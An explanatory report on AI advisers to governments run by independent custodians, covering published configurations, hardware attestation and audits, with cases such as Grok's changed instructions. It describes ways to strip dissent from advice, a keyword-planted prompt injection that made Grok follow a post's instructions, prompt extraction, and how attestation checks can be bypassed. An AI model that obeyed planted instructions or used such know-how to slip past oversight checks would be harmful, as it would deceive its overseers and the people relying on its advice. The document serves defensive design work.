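# AI advisers run by an independent custodian: attestation, published configurations and audits

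## What an independently hosted adviser is and what problem it answers

An independently hosted adviser is an AI system that advises a leader, ministry or board while a separate body runs it and controls its settings. This addresses a problem that arises whenever the people who take the advice also control the system.

Suppose a ministry uses a large language model to comment on policy drafts. For months its comments have included a warning that a rail project will overrun its budget. The minister's office finds this tiresome, since the government approved the project in spring, and adds a line to the model's standing instructions telling it not to reopen settled decisions. The warnings stop, but the briefings look as thorough as before, and nobody outside the office can tell that anything has changed. The office may have had a sensible motive, since human officials also stop arguing at some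 point. But an official who is told to drop a subject remembers the order and can record it, complain or resign, whereas a change to a model's instructions leaves no trace unless someone logs it.

In this example the minister is the *principal*, the person or body that receives the advice and makes the decision. The *adviser* is the AI system the principal consults, including its model, instructions, tools and sources. A *custodian* is a body independent of the principal that runs the adviser and controls changes to it. The ministry has none. The *configuration* is everything that shapes the answers apart from the question: the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before any question), the tools, the sources, the memory and the sampling settings.

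A model's name does not identify its configuration. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a company that hosts a model whose weights anyone can download. The company's customers cannot know whether they are getting that model, an altered version, a smaller imitation or something else. A ministry that tells parliament which model it uses therefore gives parliament little information about the system it is actually using.

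### Where dissent can disappear

Here, "dissent" means only text in an answer that counts against the principal's plan. Someone who wants less of it can intervene in at least six places.

- The weights. Anyone with a copy of the model and enough computing power can train it further on agreeable answers. The change can take the form of an adapter, a compact set of extra weights that sits on top of the original model.
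- The system prompt, as in the minister's case. This is the cheapest route, and it needs no technical skill.
- Tools and sources. If the adviser draws on a document collection and someone takes out the audit office's reports, the objections that rested on those reports go too. No instruction anywhere tells the model to be agreeable.
- Memory. Many assistants keep notes from one conversation to the next. A note that the minister dislikes caveats works much like a line in the system prompt, and it can build up without anyone having decided on it.
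- Sampling settings. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and then draws from them. If a warning turns up in three answers out of ten, a setting that always takes the likeliest wording may make it vanish altogether.
- The filter between model and reader. Software can cut or rewrite an answer after the model has produced it.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) gives a similar list of what a business must verify before it trusts a hosted AI agent's output: the model, the adapter, the tools and any other agents involved. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) covers the filter separately, starting with a developer who promises users a protective filter and then skips it or runs an altered one. An adviser's readers also face the opposite risk, that the adviser runs a filter nobody declared.

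The system's operator can also leave every component unchanged, run the system several times and choose which answer to pass on. *VET Your Agent* (2025), a scheme for checking an agent's outputs without trusting the machine's operator, lists this among the operator's powers. If 80 per cent of the answers to a question contain an objection, and the runs are independent, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one of five answers will omit it (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67).

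The model itself offers weak protection against such changes. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for checking AI agents that work across organisations, includes tests of several kinds of tampering. When the testers replaced an agent's system prompt with a hostile one, the model refused 27 per cent of the time. A check that compared the prompt's fingerprint with the approved one before the model ran stopped every attempt. Checks also raised the share of attempts stopped from 0 to 100 per cent for a substituted model, and from 81 to 100 per cent for a poisoned tool. The model would probably refuse less often in the minister's case, because models refuse instructions that look objectionable, and a request to leave settled decisions alone looks like ordinary office guidance.

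The advice can also depend on how the question is worded, which is not part of the configuration. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Germany and Switzerland, ran small tests for *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* In one, a model answered two emails about AI regulation, one from the office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, and one from the office of Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat. Both emails asked which position the evidence most strongly supports. The reply to Esken's office favoured strong regulation and the reply to Merz's office favoured caution about sweeping regulation, both with medium confidence. The emails also voiced different worries, so the name alone may not explain the reversal, and in other cases similar changes made no such difference. Still, a principal who controls only the phrasing keeps some power over the advice. Rewording a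 question, or trying several advisers, until one gives the wanted answer is known as *adviser shopping*.

### Why the advice matters

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued in *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) that the quality of AI advice matters. If AI speeds up technological change, people may need AI advice to understand what is going on, and those who rely on it most may become more successful and gain outsized influence. The quality of the advice they get would then affect many other people.

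The note sets out the advice that an AI ought to give in four scenarios and compares it with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In one scenario, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development after the safety team has reported worrying but inconclusive behaviour. The chatbots mostly produced detailed strategic analysis, but rarely questioned how the executive was making the decision or mentioned that a belief in one's own superior safety culture is convenient and hard to verify. In another, a senator's aide asks which health bills to push. A couple of the chatbots mentioned the large benefits of a pandemic preparedness bill with little political appeal, but only in passing. The work took a couple of days, and Forethought calls the conclusions very tentative.

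Even so, the result suggests a limit on what a custodian can achieve, because keeping a configuration intact preserves the model's candour but does not increase it. If commercial models seldom challenge a decision-maker's approach, a preserved adviser will seldom do so either, unless someone instructs it to.

### The four parts of the remedy

The remedy has four parts. An independent custodian ensures that any change to the adviser needs the consent of someone other than the principal. A *published configuration* shows outsiders which settings the custodian has approved and when they changed. For parts that must stay secret, the custodian publishes a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. *Remote attestation*, a statement signed by the computer's own hardware, lets someone elsewhere check that the running software matches what the custodian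 published. A *divergence audit* tests whether the adviser's answers differ from those of a *reference model* (a model in a known configuration) by more than chance would explain, so it can reveal a shift even before anyone has found the cause.

With these measures in place, the minister's office would have to send its extra line to the custodian, which could refuse it. The custodian could also accept the line, since there are fair reasons for not arguing about a railway every week, but the public record would then show that the adviser ran under an instruction to leave settled decisions alone from a certain date. If the custodian added the line secretly, the fingerprint of the running system would no longer match the published one. If someone instead removed some documents from the collection, and the attestation did not cover that collection, auditors might still notice that warnings about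 cost had become less common in the adviser's answers than in the reference model's.

The adviser has no veto, so the minister can read the warning about the rail project and build the railway anyway. Forethought's draft guidance for AI advisers likewise says that the adviser is "not a decision-maker" and should disagree openly, then help with the user's choice unless the help would be harmful. The remedy protects the chance that the objection reaches the minister, along with a record of any decision to switch it off.

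### Who might tamper

The principal is the most obvious party to suspect of biasing an AI adviser, and the custodian is the part of the remedy meant to guard against that. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* (2025) says that when officials want AI to serve a deregulatory programme, the system is "an agent of human proponents with a partisan agenda" and has no hope of being an objective analyst. The essay calls for ethical frameworks enforced by independent inspectors and backed by law.

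Handing the adviser to a custodian creates a new risk, because the custodian controls the machine and could bias the advice towards its own views or those of whoever pays it. *VET Your Agent* treats the operator of the machine as the main adversary, one who may replace models, tamper with inputs, and invent or suppress outputs. Published configurations and attestation are meant to address this risk by letting outsiders check the custodian's work without relying on its word.

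A signature from the custodian would not be enough on its own. *AEX* (2026), which proposes signed records of the answers that commercial AI services return, acknowledges that these records do not prove that an answer is true, that no hidden prompt shaped it, or which weights produced it, and that records from a malicious signer prove only who signed them.

The model's developer could train a slant into the weights before the custodian receives them. Attestation would not reveal this, since it would correctly confirm that the slanted model is running. The divergence audit could catch the slant, but only if the reference model comes from another developer, because two copies of the same developer's model would share the slant and the audit would find no divergence between them.

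The hardware maker must still be trusted, because the attestation depends on its keys. A dishonest or compromised maker could vouch for software that is not running, and none of the four parts directly addresses that risk. An audit might detect the effect on the answers, and a custodian could run the adviser on chips from two manufacturers and compare the results. Both measures reduce the dependence on the maker but do not remove it.

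Two problems remain even if the attestation, published configurations and audits all work. Someone has to appoint the custodian, and a custodian whom the minister can dismiss is not very independent. A minister who dislikes the hosted adviser can also use an ordinary chatbot on a phone, as some leaders already do.

### What governments run now

As of early December 2026, no government is publicly known to have an AI adviser run by an outside custodian, so none is known to combine all four parts. Governments have nevertheless brought AI into their highest councils, and vendors are offering it to heads of state.

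One such offer is Boston Areti AI, which the Boston Global Forum, a policy organisation, introduced in *BGF Introduces "Boston Areti AI (BAI)" to Assist Heads of State* (2025). The Forum promises daily briefings, scenario simulations up to ten years ahead and an ethical review of each major recommendation. An "Angel Mode" is meant to detect stress or decision fatigue in the leader and suggest a pause before an irreversible step. The Forum describes the product as an adviser and never an authority, with a separate instance for each nation and no sharing of data across borders without sovereign approval. It named no customer and did not explain who would control the configuration of each instance. A leader who could switch off the prompts to pause would be in the same position as the minister's office.

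The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in practice. In June 2025 its prime minister announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026 (The National, *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*, 2025). In September 2026 the Cabinet launched a Cabinet AI Advisor made up of 32 specialised advisers. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, they assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject before the Cabinet and base their recommendations on "an approved set of inputs and sources". Whoever approves that set decides which evidence can support an objection, and the announcement does not identify the approver. It covers confidentiality and cybersecurity but does not mention an outside host, a published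 configuration, attestation or an audit of the answers.

The system also links new topics to past Cabinet decisions, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). Depending on its configuration, that could help ministers notice a contradiction or lead the adviser to treat earlier decisions as fixed. Sultan Al Raisi, one of the Emirati specialists in Al Bayan's *خبراء إماراتيون* (2026), welcomed the system and added that AI's growing role in policy needs clear rules on transparency, verification and accountability. The UAE is also setting up an Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which will report directly to the Cabinet, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Unifies AI, Data and Cybersecurity Under New Cabinet-Level Authority*. That reporting line would make it a poor custodian for the Cabinet's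 own adviser.

In September 2025, Kazakhstan's state investment fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went beyond taking advice from AI and gave a system called SKAI a seat on its board. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's office describes SKAI as an independent member with voting rights, but the fund's *Board of Directors* page gives little evidence of that independence. The government is the sole shareholder and decides who sits on the board, the prime minister chairs it, and the four independent directors are all human. The fund also says that SKAI's data never leaves the fund's premises, which is a reasonable way to protect secrets but also keeps outsiders from seeing the configuration. By the time of Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025*, SKAI had taken part in six board meetings.

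The Albanian Government presents Diella as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, an executive title. A commentary in European Western Balkans (2025) objected that no independent watchdog examines how Diella operates. Romania's ION, an honorary government adviser from 2023, came out of a partnership with a private company, Humans.ai. The OECD describes ION's job as passing on what citizens thought, which is different from scrutinising the government's plans.

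AlgorithmWatch found lower-ranking officials using both in-house and commercial chatbots. The Swiss GovGPT runs on a Meta model with public weights. Britain built its own tool, Redbox, on commercial models, but by October 2025 it was winding Redbox down and the Cabinet Office was moving to Google's Gemini. A commercial host is outside the ministry, but the ministry is its customer, so the host has little reason to refuse a request to add a line to the system prompt.

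## Grok's changed instructions and the publication of system prompts

In 2025, changes to its instructions publicly altered the answers of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. The incidents show how outsiders discover a changed instruction and what happened when a company promised to publish its instructions, although Grok is not a government adviser and xAI had no custodian.

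### Three incidents in 2025

In February, the search instructions of the newly released Grok 3 included the line "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat reported that a user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of the line, which he could find because xAI let Grok show users its prompt. According to Fortune (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and blamed an employee who had made it without asking anyone. He said the employee had recently come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. xAI removed the line after users complained, when Grok 3 had been available for less than a week.

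Removing the line did not fully restore the earlier answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in tests that April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that xAI had trained the model further or adjusted its output probabilities, but could not check. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for openness about such controls too.

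The second incident began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when someone edited the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. For several hours the bot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Aric Toler, a reporter at The New York Times, was the first to document it, and many users posted screenshots. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, someone then deleted many of the replies, and xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. In its statement, which VentureBeat reprinted, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had bypassed its review process. The company did not name the person who made the edit or give its wording.

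xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code that keeps a dated record of every change, so that the public could comment on each edit. It would stop employees from changing a prompt without review. And a team would watch Grok's answers around the clock.

The third incident came less than eight weeks later. Over the weekend of 5 and 6 July, according to a report carried by TechYes, xAI updated the published prompt to tell Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Another line told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and said it need not repeat this to the user. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that by the morning of 8 July users were already citing the new text as evidence of such a tilt. That day Grok praised Hitler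 and called itself "MechaHitler". In the evening xAI removed the two lines from the published prompt and paused the bot's replies.

Many observers blamed the two lines. On 12 July, xAI instead blamed an update to "an upstream code path", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI said the update, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, had brought a set of old instructions back into use for 16 hours. One of these described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison reported in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (2025) that he found no such text in the history of the published prompts. If xAI's account is right, people who relied on the published prompts blamed the wrong lines.

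The changed instructions may not fully explain Grok's behavior. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying model. In Willison's posts on xAI, the programmer Ian Bicking objects that a small prompt change does not push other companies' models into Nazism, and concludes that Grok's training must have left it unusually easy to push.

The July incident also tested the other two remedies. The faulty update changed code that assembles the prompt, so a review of prompt edits alone could have missed it. The update was active for 16 hours, which is a long time if a team was monitoring Grok day and night.

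### What became of xAI's repository

For a few months xAI kept publishing changes to its prompts. On 15 July it published another, after users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving an opinion. xAI said the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and so looked for the company's. The new line, which Willison (2025) quoted from GitHub, told Grok to rely on its "independent analysis". In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) still described xAI as regularly publishing prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and other uses.

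In late September 2026, xAI's list of its public repositories gave 18 November 2025 as the date of the last change to Grok's published prompts, although the company had updated three other repositories in September. In January 2026, during an outcry over sexualised images of women and children, critics quoted Grok's published safety rules, which told it to assume good intent behind requests for images of young women. According to Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*, xAI had last updated those rules two months earlier, so readers could not know whether Grok was still using them.

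The company, by then called SpaceXAI, turned to publication again in July 2026. A security researcher had found that its coding tool, Grok Build, uploaded users' entire code repositories, in one test sending 5.1 gigabytes when the task needed 192 kilobytes. SpaceXAI switched off the uploads and released the tool's source code to regain trust. But Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026) pointed out that a setting on the company's servers had stopped the uploads, so the company could in theory resume them without changing the software on users' machines.

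### Which other developers publish prompts

Anthropic has published prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024. The Future of Life Institute found no published prompts for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, and by April 2026 Willison (2026) was calling Anthropic the only major lab that published the prompts of its chat products. Some companies are more open about their coding tools. OpenAI's Codex and Mistral's Vibe include their prompts in public source code.

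Anthropic's record also has gaps. By late November 2026, its *System prompts* page explained that, for current models, the company publishes only one version of the core prompt, which is used in some chats with web search off. It does not publish the versions used in other chats, including all chats with web search on. The October version of the page didn't explain this, so a reader could easily have assumed the published prompt was the only one.

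A customer who builds on a commercial model may also be subject to hidden instructions from the supplier. In August 2025 Willison found that GPT-5 could give the current date through OpenAI's API even though he had not supplied it. Another user extracted what looked like a hidden prompt, including a setting for fairly short answers. Willison could not confirm the text but thought it was probably accurate (Willison's posts on system prompts). A custodian who rented such a model could publish all of its own instructions and still omit one added by the supplier.

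The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Its signatories commit to including the system prompt in the safety report they file with the EU's AI Office. The office can then question the prompt, though the public may never see it.

### What outsiders can do with a published prompt

Readers of published system prompts can compare versions and object to changes. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), Willison described turning Anthropic's published prompts into a dated history. Claude Fable 5.1's prompt had gained a long section against reproducing lyrics within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. Willison had an OpenAI model summarise each change because he did not trust Claude to summarise its own instructions.

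Another change, the line "disclaimers and caveats are brief" in Fable 5.1's prompt, matters more for an adviser. Many people want brief caveats from a consumer chatbot, but in a ministry's adviser the same line could shorten the warning about the rail project to half a sentence, and nobody involved would think of it as tampering. If the line is public, the audit office can notice it and ask for an exception for large projects.

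All this depends on the published text being the text in use. Publication alone cannot prove that, so the proof has to come from the machine running the model. xAI updated its repository by hand, and Willison suggested publishing each new prompt automatically when it takes effect. That would keep a company from forgetting to publish a change, but it would not stop the company from sending the model a second set of instructions through other code, which by xAI's account is roughly what happened by accident in July.

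### What a fuller record would contain

The custodian of a government adviser would have to publish a record of the adviser's whole configuration, not just its prompt. That includes the weights, the sampling settings, any filter on the answers and the code that assembles the prompt. According to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, xAI published its prompts as template files, and a reader who has only the templates cannot know what the software inserts into them or which one it picks.

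The custodian can publish only the fingerprint of a secret item, such as a confidential cost forecast among the adviser's sources. Outsiders can then see when the forecast changes, and an auditor with clearance can check that the document the custodian shows them matches the fingerprint. However, a plain fingerprint is unsafe for short secrets. If a hidden setting is either "on" or "off", anyone can compute both fingerprints and see which one matches. The custodian can prevent this by adding a long random string to the secret before taking the fingerprint, and giving that string only to the auditors.

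Each change needs a date and a reason, and people need to see it before it takes effect. xAI's readers learned of the July lines only after they were in the prompt. Suppose instead that the minister's office from the rail example asks the custodian for its line about settled decisions. The entry might look like this, with invented details:

| Item | Entry 14 |
|---|---|
| Component | System prompt, section on risks |
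| Published | 3 March |
| Takes effect | 17 March |
| Requested by | Minister's office |
| Old text | "Mention serious risks to any project under discussion." |
| New text | "Mention serious risks to projects awaiting approval. Do not reopen approved projects." |
| Reason | The government has approved the rail project, and every weekly briefing repeats the same warning. |
| Expected effect | Fewer warnings about the cost of approved projects |
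| Fingerprint of the whole prompt | Old: 7c1e… New: b940… |
| Review date | 17 September |

The audit office reads the entry on 4 March. It accepts that weekly repetition is tiresome, but points out that the new text would have the adviser give no warning even if the rail forecast rose by a third. It proposes adding "unless the forecast cost now exceeds the approved budget". The custodian agrees and publishes a revised entry with a new fingerprint, which restarts the two weeks. The minister's office gets shorter briefings, and the warning will return if the forecast cost exceeds the budget.

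Once the change is in force, a journalist can download the full prompt, compute its fingerprint and compare it with the entry. A match shows that the journalist has the text the custodian recorded, but not that the custodian has left the entry unchanged since March. To check that, outsiders need their own copies of the entry or a public log that makes later changes detectable.

xAI was right to act the same evening on 8 July, because a two-week notice period would have kept a harmful instruction running. The rules could allow an immediate change in an emergency if the custodian publishes it within hours and it expires after, say, ten days unless it goes through the normal procedure. The time limit matters because a principal who wants to avoid objections may label ordinary changes as emergencies.

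### Whether publication helps manipulators

Publishing an adviser's instructions may make it easier to find ways around them, but secrecy protects prompts poorly. Pliny the Liberator, in *Claude Fable 5's system prompt leaked*, posted a text of about 120,000 characters within roughly a day of the model's release. A popular public collection listed by Trendshift holds prompts extracted from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Willison argued in the Hacker News discussion *Grok 4 Heavy Protects it's System prompt* that such texts are usually accurate, because different people using different tricks recover the same words.

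Attackers often do not need to see the system prompt. In February 2025 Fabian Stelzer posted instructions on X with an invented keyword. When a user typed the keyword, Grok's search found the post and the chatbot followed its instructions, replying with a haiku praising an AI product. Grok was vulnerable because it used posts on X as a source. An adviser that reads lobbyists' submissions has the same weakness, whether or not its prompt is public.

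Officials in the principal's own office are best placed to exploit a published prompt. If the prompt requires a warning for any project that costs more than a billion, an official can avoid the warning by presenting a 1.2 billion project as two projects of 600 million each. It therefore makes sense to keep exact thresholds and the auditors' test questions secret and publish only their cryptographic hashes. The general instructions should stay public, because officials can probably extract them from the adviser anyway, and secrecy would mostly hide them from everyone else.

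Leaks are also a poor substitute for publication when few people use a system. Users caught the February line and the May edit because so many people were talking to Grok, and because in May it answered unrelated questions, such as one about baseball, by discussing South Africa. A cabinet's AI adviser might have only thirty users, most of whom work for the person who asked for a change to its instructions, and a missing warning is much harder to spot than an irrelevant answer.

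## Private AI services that prove what software they run

Someone who reads a published prompt cannot tell whether the AI system is using it. Apple and Cohere, a Canadian AI company, address a similar problem in their private AI services by having the servers prove which software they are running before a customer's device sends any data. Both companies do this to keep customers' data private, but a custodian could use the same technique to prove that an adviser runs under its published instructions.

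### Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Cohere's Model Vault

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. A model has to read a request to answer it, so Apple could not use the end-to-end encryption that stops messaging companies from reading messages. In an ordinary data centre, the operator can promise not to keep requests, but customers cannot check the promise, and an engineer fixing a fault may copy their data by accident. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers that have no remote logins or general-purpose logging and that delete each request after answering it. Customers' devices send data only to servers that can prove they are running software from a public list.

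Apple's Private Cloud Compute at first ran only on Apple chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026 Apple announced that the service would also run on Google Cloud, using Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips (GPUs) and Google's Titan security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple planned to phase in the protections on Google Cloud during a summer preview and update its security guide later in the year. InfoQ (2026) reported that Apple is keeping its own servers running alongside Google's.

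Cohere (2026) launched Model Vault in January, a service that runs models for business customers. An encrypted version is meant to keep the customers' data secret even from Cohere. This version uses AMD or Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs, which a custodian could also rent, whereas Apple builds its servers only for itself.

### How a server proves what it is running

A trusted execution environment is part of a processor that isolates running code and data from whoever operates the machine. The processor encrypts the environment's memory, so an administrator who reads it sees only scrambled data. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the encrypted vault's environment consists of a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a physical one) and a GPU, joined by an encrypted link.

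Isolation does not help if the wrong software is inside. The hardware therefore takes a *measurement*, a cryptographic fingerprint of the software, as it loads. It adds each component to a running value:

new value = hash(old value, hash(next component))

The hash function computes the fingerprints, and in practice nobody can find two inputs that give the same one. Changing one component therefore changes its fingerprint and all the later ones. On Intel processors, separate registers record the firmware, the operating system and the workload. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* explains that the workload can include the software that runs the model and its configuration.

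The chip then signs the measurement with a private key that stays inside the chip. This signed statement is the attestation. The manufacturer vouches for the matching public key with a certificate, which it signs with another key, and so on up a chain to a root key that the manufacturer publishes. Anyone with the root key can check that a genuine chip signed the attestation.

Suppose a law firm wants a model in a Cohere vault to summarise a confidential contract. The vault runs on an AMD processor, and the firm runs a small checking program, which Cohere calls a proxy, on its own network. Based on Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the connection works like this:

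1. The vault starts, and the hardware measures what it loads. The vault generates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one in its isolated memory.
2. The firm's proxy sends the vault a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
3. The vault replies with signed evidence that covers its measurements, the nonce and its public key.
4. The proxy follows the processor's certificate chain up to AMD. For the GPU, it uses an NVIDIA service that compares the GPU's measurements with NVIDIA's reference values.
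5. The proxy checks that the evidence contains its own nonce. Without this check, the operator could record the evidence on Monday, install different software on Tuesday and play back Monday's recording.
6. The proxy compares the measurements with the approved ones in a published policy. It also checks that debugging is off, because debugging tools would let the operator look inside.
7. If any check fails, the proxy refuses to connect, and the contract never leaves the firm.
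8. If every check passes, the proxy encrypts the contract with the vault's public key. The signed evidence covers that key, so nobody in between can substitute their own. The vault decrypts the contract, the model summarises it, and the vault encrypts the summary before sending it back.

The firm also receives an attestation certificate with every response, although proving that one particular answer came from one particular configuration takes further steps.

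An Intel service checks the evidence from Intel processors and issues a token valid for a few minutes. The firm then relies on Intel for both the chip and the check. Intel can prove that its checking service runs unmodified code, but that proof also depends on Intel's chips.

In Apple's service, the user's own device makes these checks. On Apple's own servers, the certificate chain leads back to Apple, which also made the chips, so the checks depend heavily on how carefully Apple issues the certificates. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components, seals the server with a tamper switch and inspects it again at the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple (2026) also published a SOC 3 report, a standard public report on a company's controls, which covers how it prepared these servers between May 2025 and April 2026.

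### Why a matching measurement is not enough

A match shows that a server is running approved software, but not what the software does or whether everyone sees the same list of approved versions.

Apple addresses the problem of differing lists with a *transparency log*, a public list that it can add entries to but can't remove them from undetected. In a typical log, the operator hashes every entry, hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until a single root hash remains. Changing any old entry would change the root. Proving that an entry is in a log of a million takes only about 20 hashes, because the number of hashes halves at every level (2²⁰ is about a million). The operator can also prove that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. A dishonest operator might show one log to the minister and another to the press, but the minister and the press would notice the difference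 if they compared roots. In the rail example, such a log would let the journalist check that the custodian had left the entry about settled decisions unchanged since March.

Apple promises to publish the software behind each measurement within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update comes out. A phone may therefore rely on software that no outsider has yet been able to inspect. An adviser could help prepare an entire budget in that time, so the advance notice for changes to its instructions should also cover changes to its software.

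#### From source code to running program

Inspectors usually want to read source code, but computers run the program that a compiler produces from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by an AI security company and the developer of Claude, notes that whoever compiles the program could add something that is not in the source. The paper's main remedy is a *reproducible build*, a procedure that produces exactly the same program from the same source every time. One party compiles and publishes the program, and others compile the source themselves and compare the results.

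Cohere uses reproducible builds and makes the vault's code public. Apple publishes its compiled programs but only part of the source, and outsiders cannot reproduce the builds. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) criticize this in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* and describe a case in which the published source was misleading. Each request to Apple's servers carries a token that shows the device may use the service. In the published code, the server checks the token's signature. When the researchers overwrote the signature with zeros, the server still answered, apparently because the check was switched off. This did not expose anyone's data, and a request still needed another valid token. The researchers say that after they reported their findings, Apple clarified its documentation but did not change the checks.

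#### Approved software can still misbehave

Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, tested what happens when someone approves the wrong program. They built two small servers of their own and a client that, like an Apple device, checked each server's attestation and looked up its measurement in a log. Both servers resized photographs and returned them, but one also secretly kept information about each picture. The researchers put both programs in the log.

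The client accepted both servers, which returned identical files for all 27 test photographs. The secret information was a *gradient*, a set of numbers that describes how training on an example would adjust a model. For a neuron in the model's first layer, the gradient of the weights equals the input multiplied by the gradient of the bias (a constant that the neuron adds). Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient therefore gives the input, which let the researchers recover a 64-by-64-pixel version of every photograph almost perfectly. The gradient took up only about 48 kilobytes per photograph.

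When the researchers removed the second server's measurement from the log, the client rejected that server. The checks worked, but approving the program was a mistake. A custodian could make the same mistake by approving adviser software with a filter that deletes warnings about cost. A divergence audit might catch that filter because it would change the answers, whereas secret copying leaves them the same.

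Somebody therefore has to read the code, which is easier when the code is short. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, built a relay that passes requests to commercial AI models without letting its operator read or change them. The part that customers must trust has 851 lines of code. The team planted ten violations of the relay's security rules and had two AI coding agents look for them. One agent found eight and the other found all ten. Software that runs a large model is much longer, and someone who wants to hide a flaw will probably hide it better than a team planting test cases. Still, a custodian could keep the code that handles prompts, sources and filters short and separate, so that the audit office can read it after every change.

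### Using a privacy design to protect advice

Private Cloud Compute protects users from whoever runs the servers. The custodian of an AI adviser must also protect the advice from the adviser's user, the principal. A service can protect users well without protecting the advice at all.

In Apple's service, the user's device assembles the whole request, including the prompt, the choice of model and the settings. Dittmar and colleagues switched off two protections on a Mac and wrote a chat program that sent its own requests to Apple's servers. They gave the model CVs that were identical except for the names, and it declined to choose because the candidates were equally qualified. When they changed the system prompt to force a choice, the model always picked the first candidate. Apple need not treat this as a breach, since the researchers changed only their own requests and not its servers. But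 those requests still went through the component that checks attestation, so a minister's office with the same control over its requests could remove the warning about the rail project and every attestation check would still succeed.

The system prompt must therefore be inside what the hardware measures, and the service must reject any other system instructions. The same applies, with some differences, to the rest of the configuration:

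| Part | How to bring it under the check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The measured software loads only weights with the published fingerprint. | The developer may have trained in a slant. |
| System prompt | It is part of the measured files, and users cannot replace it. | The principal can put instructions in the question. |
| Tools and sources | The measured files list the permitted tools and the fingerprint of the document collection. | A website that the adviser consults may change. |
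| Memory | The adviser keeps no notes, or keeps them in a file that auditors can inspect. | Without notes, users have to repeat the background. |
| Sampling settings | The measured files fix them. | The principal can ask again until the answer suits. |
| Filter | It runs inside the trusted execution environment. | An aide can cut the answer after it arrives. |

The weights need their own fingerprint because a measurement of the software may not cover them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general program that can load many models, so that people do not have to inspect new code for each one. The program's measurement would stay the same if someone swapped the model, so an adviser's custodian would have to add the fingerprint of the permitted weights to the measured configuration.

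Sources are harder because they change constantly. If the audit office issues a new report on Friday, the custodian can add it to the collection and log a new fingerprint and a list of what changed. Anyone who later removes the report has to log that too. The custodian can't do this for live sources, but it can limit where the adviser looks. In the relay by Xie and colleagues, the measured software contains the list of permitted destinations, so the operator can choose among them but cannot add others. A similar list could let the adviser consult the statistics office and prevent anyone from quietly redirecting it to the ministry's press releases.

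Instructions inside a question are harder still. An official can always type "leave settled decisions alone" above a request for a briefing, and software cannot reliably tell an instruction from the rest of a question. The custodian could use the system prompt to instruct the adviser to mention such a request at the top of its answer. The minister would then know that someone had asked the adviser to leave out the objections, unless someone deleted the note.

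#### Enforcing the check against the principal

The law firm's proxy works because the firm wants to be protected. The minister's office may not want protection from its own changes to the adviser. Since it controls its own computers, it could replace a program that refuses to connect to an altered adviser with one that connects anyway.

*Confidential Inference Systems* describes a mechanism that could work on the server instead. It is meant to let a developer run a model on someone else's computers without revealing the weights. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key in a separate key service. The server sends its attestation to the key service, which releases the key only if the measurement is on the approved list. A custodian could enforce the published configuration the same way. If a technician added the minister's line to the system prompt without approval, the measurement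 would change, the key service would withhold the key, and the adviser would not start.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that whoever can edit the key service's list can get around this. An adviser's key service should therefore require two bodies, such as the custodian and the audit office, to approve each change. If the weights are public, a ministry can also download a copy and run it with any prompt, but it could not pass that copy off as the custodian's adviser to anyone who checks the attestation.

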